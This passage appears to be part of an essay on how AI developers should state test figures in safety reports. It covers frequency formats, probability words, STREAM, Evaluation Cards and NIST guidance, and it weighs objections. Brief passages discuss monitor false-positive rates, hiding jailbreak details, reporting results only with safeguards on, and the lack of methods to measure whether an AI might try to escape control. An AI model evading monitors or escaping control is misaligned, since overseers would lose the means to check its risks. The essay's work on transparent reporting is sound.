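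In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students problems of this kind. The students solved 16% of them when the information was in probabilities and 46% when it was in natural frequencies. In 1998 the two researchers found a similar effect in 48 physicians, who solved 10% with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 studies in 2017 and found a smaller average benefit, with natural frequencies raising the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%.

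Safety documents need to give counts when they describe a monitor, because readers can't tell from "99% accurate" how many flagged requests are harmful. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and 100 requests in a million are harmful. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 flagged requests would be harmful.

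For a single rate, frequencies have no advantage over percentages. In 2011 Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz gave nearly 3,000 American adults tables of a drug's benefits and harms in five numerical formats. People understood percentages slightly better than "x in 1,000", especially when they had to find the difference between two risks. Writing "2,970 of 3,000 (99.0%)" gives readers both the percentage and the size of the test.

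Readers come closer to the intended meaning of a probability word when the sentence also gives its numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". David Budescu and colleagues found this using sentences from climate reports, first with 223 volunteers in 2009 and later with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested where the range should go, showing 924 people online the probability words that American intelligence agencies use. With the range in brackets after the word, 66% of interpretations matched the official definition, compared with 32% for the word alone. A table of definitions one click away did not help much, and neither did a pop-up note. Defining "rare" in an appendix to a system card will probably not help much either.

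Schwartz and Woloshin's drug facts box is a short table that shows what happened to people who took a drug and to people who didn't. In 2009, they and Gilbert Welch published trials in which some American adults saw drug advertisements with the box and others saw the same advertisements with the usual fine print. When asked how much a statin reduced risk, 72% of those who saw the box gave the right amount, compared with 9% of the others. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. In a second trial, on heartburn drugs, 68% of people with the box chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those without it.

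| Format | Tested on | Correct with the format | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Students | 46% | 16% |
| Natural frequencies | Physicians | 46% | 10% |
| Word with a range in brackets | People online | 66% | 32% |
| Drug facts box | American adults | 72% | 9% |

Only the second row comes from experts, and their expertise was in medicine rather than statistics. The rows measure different skills, so the table does not rank the formats. The box is the closest model for an uplift table because both show two groups' results side by side.

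### What current guidance asks for

STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, is the guidance that comes closest to describing how to state a quantity in full. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and elsewhere (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Under its checklist, developers report how many items a test had, how they scored it, who or what graded the answers, which safeguards were on, how uncertain the scores are, how the results support the overall conclusion and which results would have changed that conclusion. A STREAM score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well with a poor test.

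*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects published results and marks what is missing. The tool replaces a bare score such as "0.994 on MATH" (a mathematics benchmark) with a path to the exact set of questions and scoring rule. Its four warning signals cover missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

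Their audit of about 102,000 results from AI benchmarks in general shows how far current practice is from a full statement. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. One missing setting is enough to be counted in the 96.5%, so the figure does not mean that almost no result is reproducible. More worryingly, when more than one organization had reported a score for the same thing, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

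In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share test details and qualify their claims. A companion report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The uncertainty interval for the second is usually wider, so readers need to know which interval the developer reported.

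Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign it and build the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report with their test results, samples of inputs and outputs, and reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They may estimate risk in numbers or in words, so an estimate of "low" can be enough. The public may get only a summary.

| Guidance | Parts of the full statement it asks for | Parts it leaves out or leaves open |
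|---|---|---|
| STREAM checklist | Count, setting, grading rule, uncertainty, supported conclusion | A separate item for what the interval omits or which conclusions the figure does not support |
| Evaluation Cards (warning signals) | Reference class, setting, grading rule | Intervals and conclusions |
| Anthropic's wellbeing guidance | Grading rule, matching setting, agreement between graders, companion figure | Intervals and upper limits |
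| NIST draft | Test details, uncertainty, qualified claims | Uplift trials and attacks by human testers, which are outside its scope |
| EU Code of Practice | Test results and the reasoning behind the decision | A set form for rates, intervals or limits |

Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests at least 1,000 items for simple tests and 100 for long conversations, but doesn't ask for an interval. Even if a model passed every item, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.3% in the first case and 3% in the second, so the limit is still worth reporting when a test meets the minimum size.

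Developers would have to combine these documents to get every part. ISED's guidance comes closest to a general version, because it calls for the purpose, method, exact system, intervals, limitations and any conflict of interest. None of the five documents in the table calls for a one-sentence version of the claim that readers would still understand correctly if it were quoted alone.

### Objections to fuller statements

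Many people will not read a longer statement, so developers can put one sentence first, a table below it and the full method in an appendix. Reuel and colleagues' tool shows researchers and policymakers different views of the same evidence. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) rewrites a dense passage about weapons tests from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for several audiences while keeping its uncertainty. But this layering works only for details that readers can safely miss. Wintle and colleagues found that people gained little from definitions one click away, and many shoppers in the FTC's study of window advertisements overlooked the average saving even though it was on the same page. A condition that changes the meaning of a figure therefore has to go in the first sentence, which has room for only a few such conditions.

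Longer documentation also takes more time to write. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms, so their tool fills in its records automatically. But it can't recover information that developers never published. The median benchmark in their audit had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

An upper limit can look like a guarantee. Zhu and Chang decided in advance to accept a false alarm rate of up to 20%. Their upper limit was 13.9%, so their protocol printed "SAFETY CONFIRMED". They explain that this does not mean zero false alarms, but anyone who sees only the label will miss that. Developers can reduce the problem by printing the count before the limit, as in "0 of 20, so the rate could be as high as 13.9%". "Could be as high as" sounds less like a promise than "below". But the phrase may cause the opposite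 mistake, because the shoppers in the FTC's study often treated a maximum as the usual result. A reader of the invented attack test might conclude that 22% of testers will succeed, even though none of the 12 in the test did. No experiment has tested whether listing the conclusions readers should not draw prevents either mistake.

Some details would help attackers. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions and jailbreak methods from the public but describe how they built the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party and print its statement in the report. Neither approach requires a developer to hide how many prompts it used or how wide the interval is.

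The reply is weaker for some of the numbers themselves. A table of failure rates by subject shows an attacker where to start, and a success rate that climbs with repeated attempts shows that retrying helps. Secrecy also has commercial uses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as a second reason for not publishing everything, and describes giving METR access similar to an employee's so that METR can publish its own conclusions.

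Outside reviewers can only partly replace published evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, standardized claims that anyone could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without these, a reviewer's statement adds a second private judgment to the developer's. Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that outsiders couldn't tell how far companies had underestimated their own models. A third party with good access could find out, but readers would still have to trust its report.

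A developer that knows all the formats can choose the most flattering one. A standard format limits this, and reporting counts with totals limits it further, because readers can then work out the failure rate, the ratio or the interval. If a developer prints "2,970 of 3,000", it gains little by choosing "99% harmless" over "1% harmful".

But the developer still chooses the test. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies that published results only for models with safeguards already on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Companies have also tried several versions of a model on a benchmark to get a better score. Each of those results could come with a correct count, total and interval. It would help if developers committed to the test and the pass mark in advance, as Zhu and Chang did. Companies seldom do this in public, and ISED warns that overly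 rigid rules can encourage gaming.
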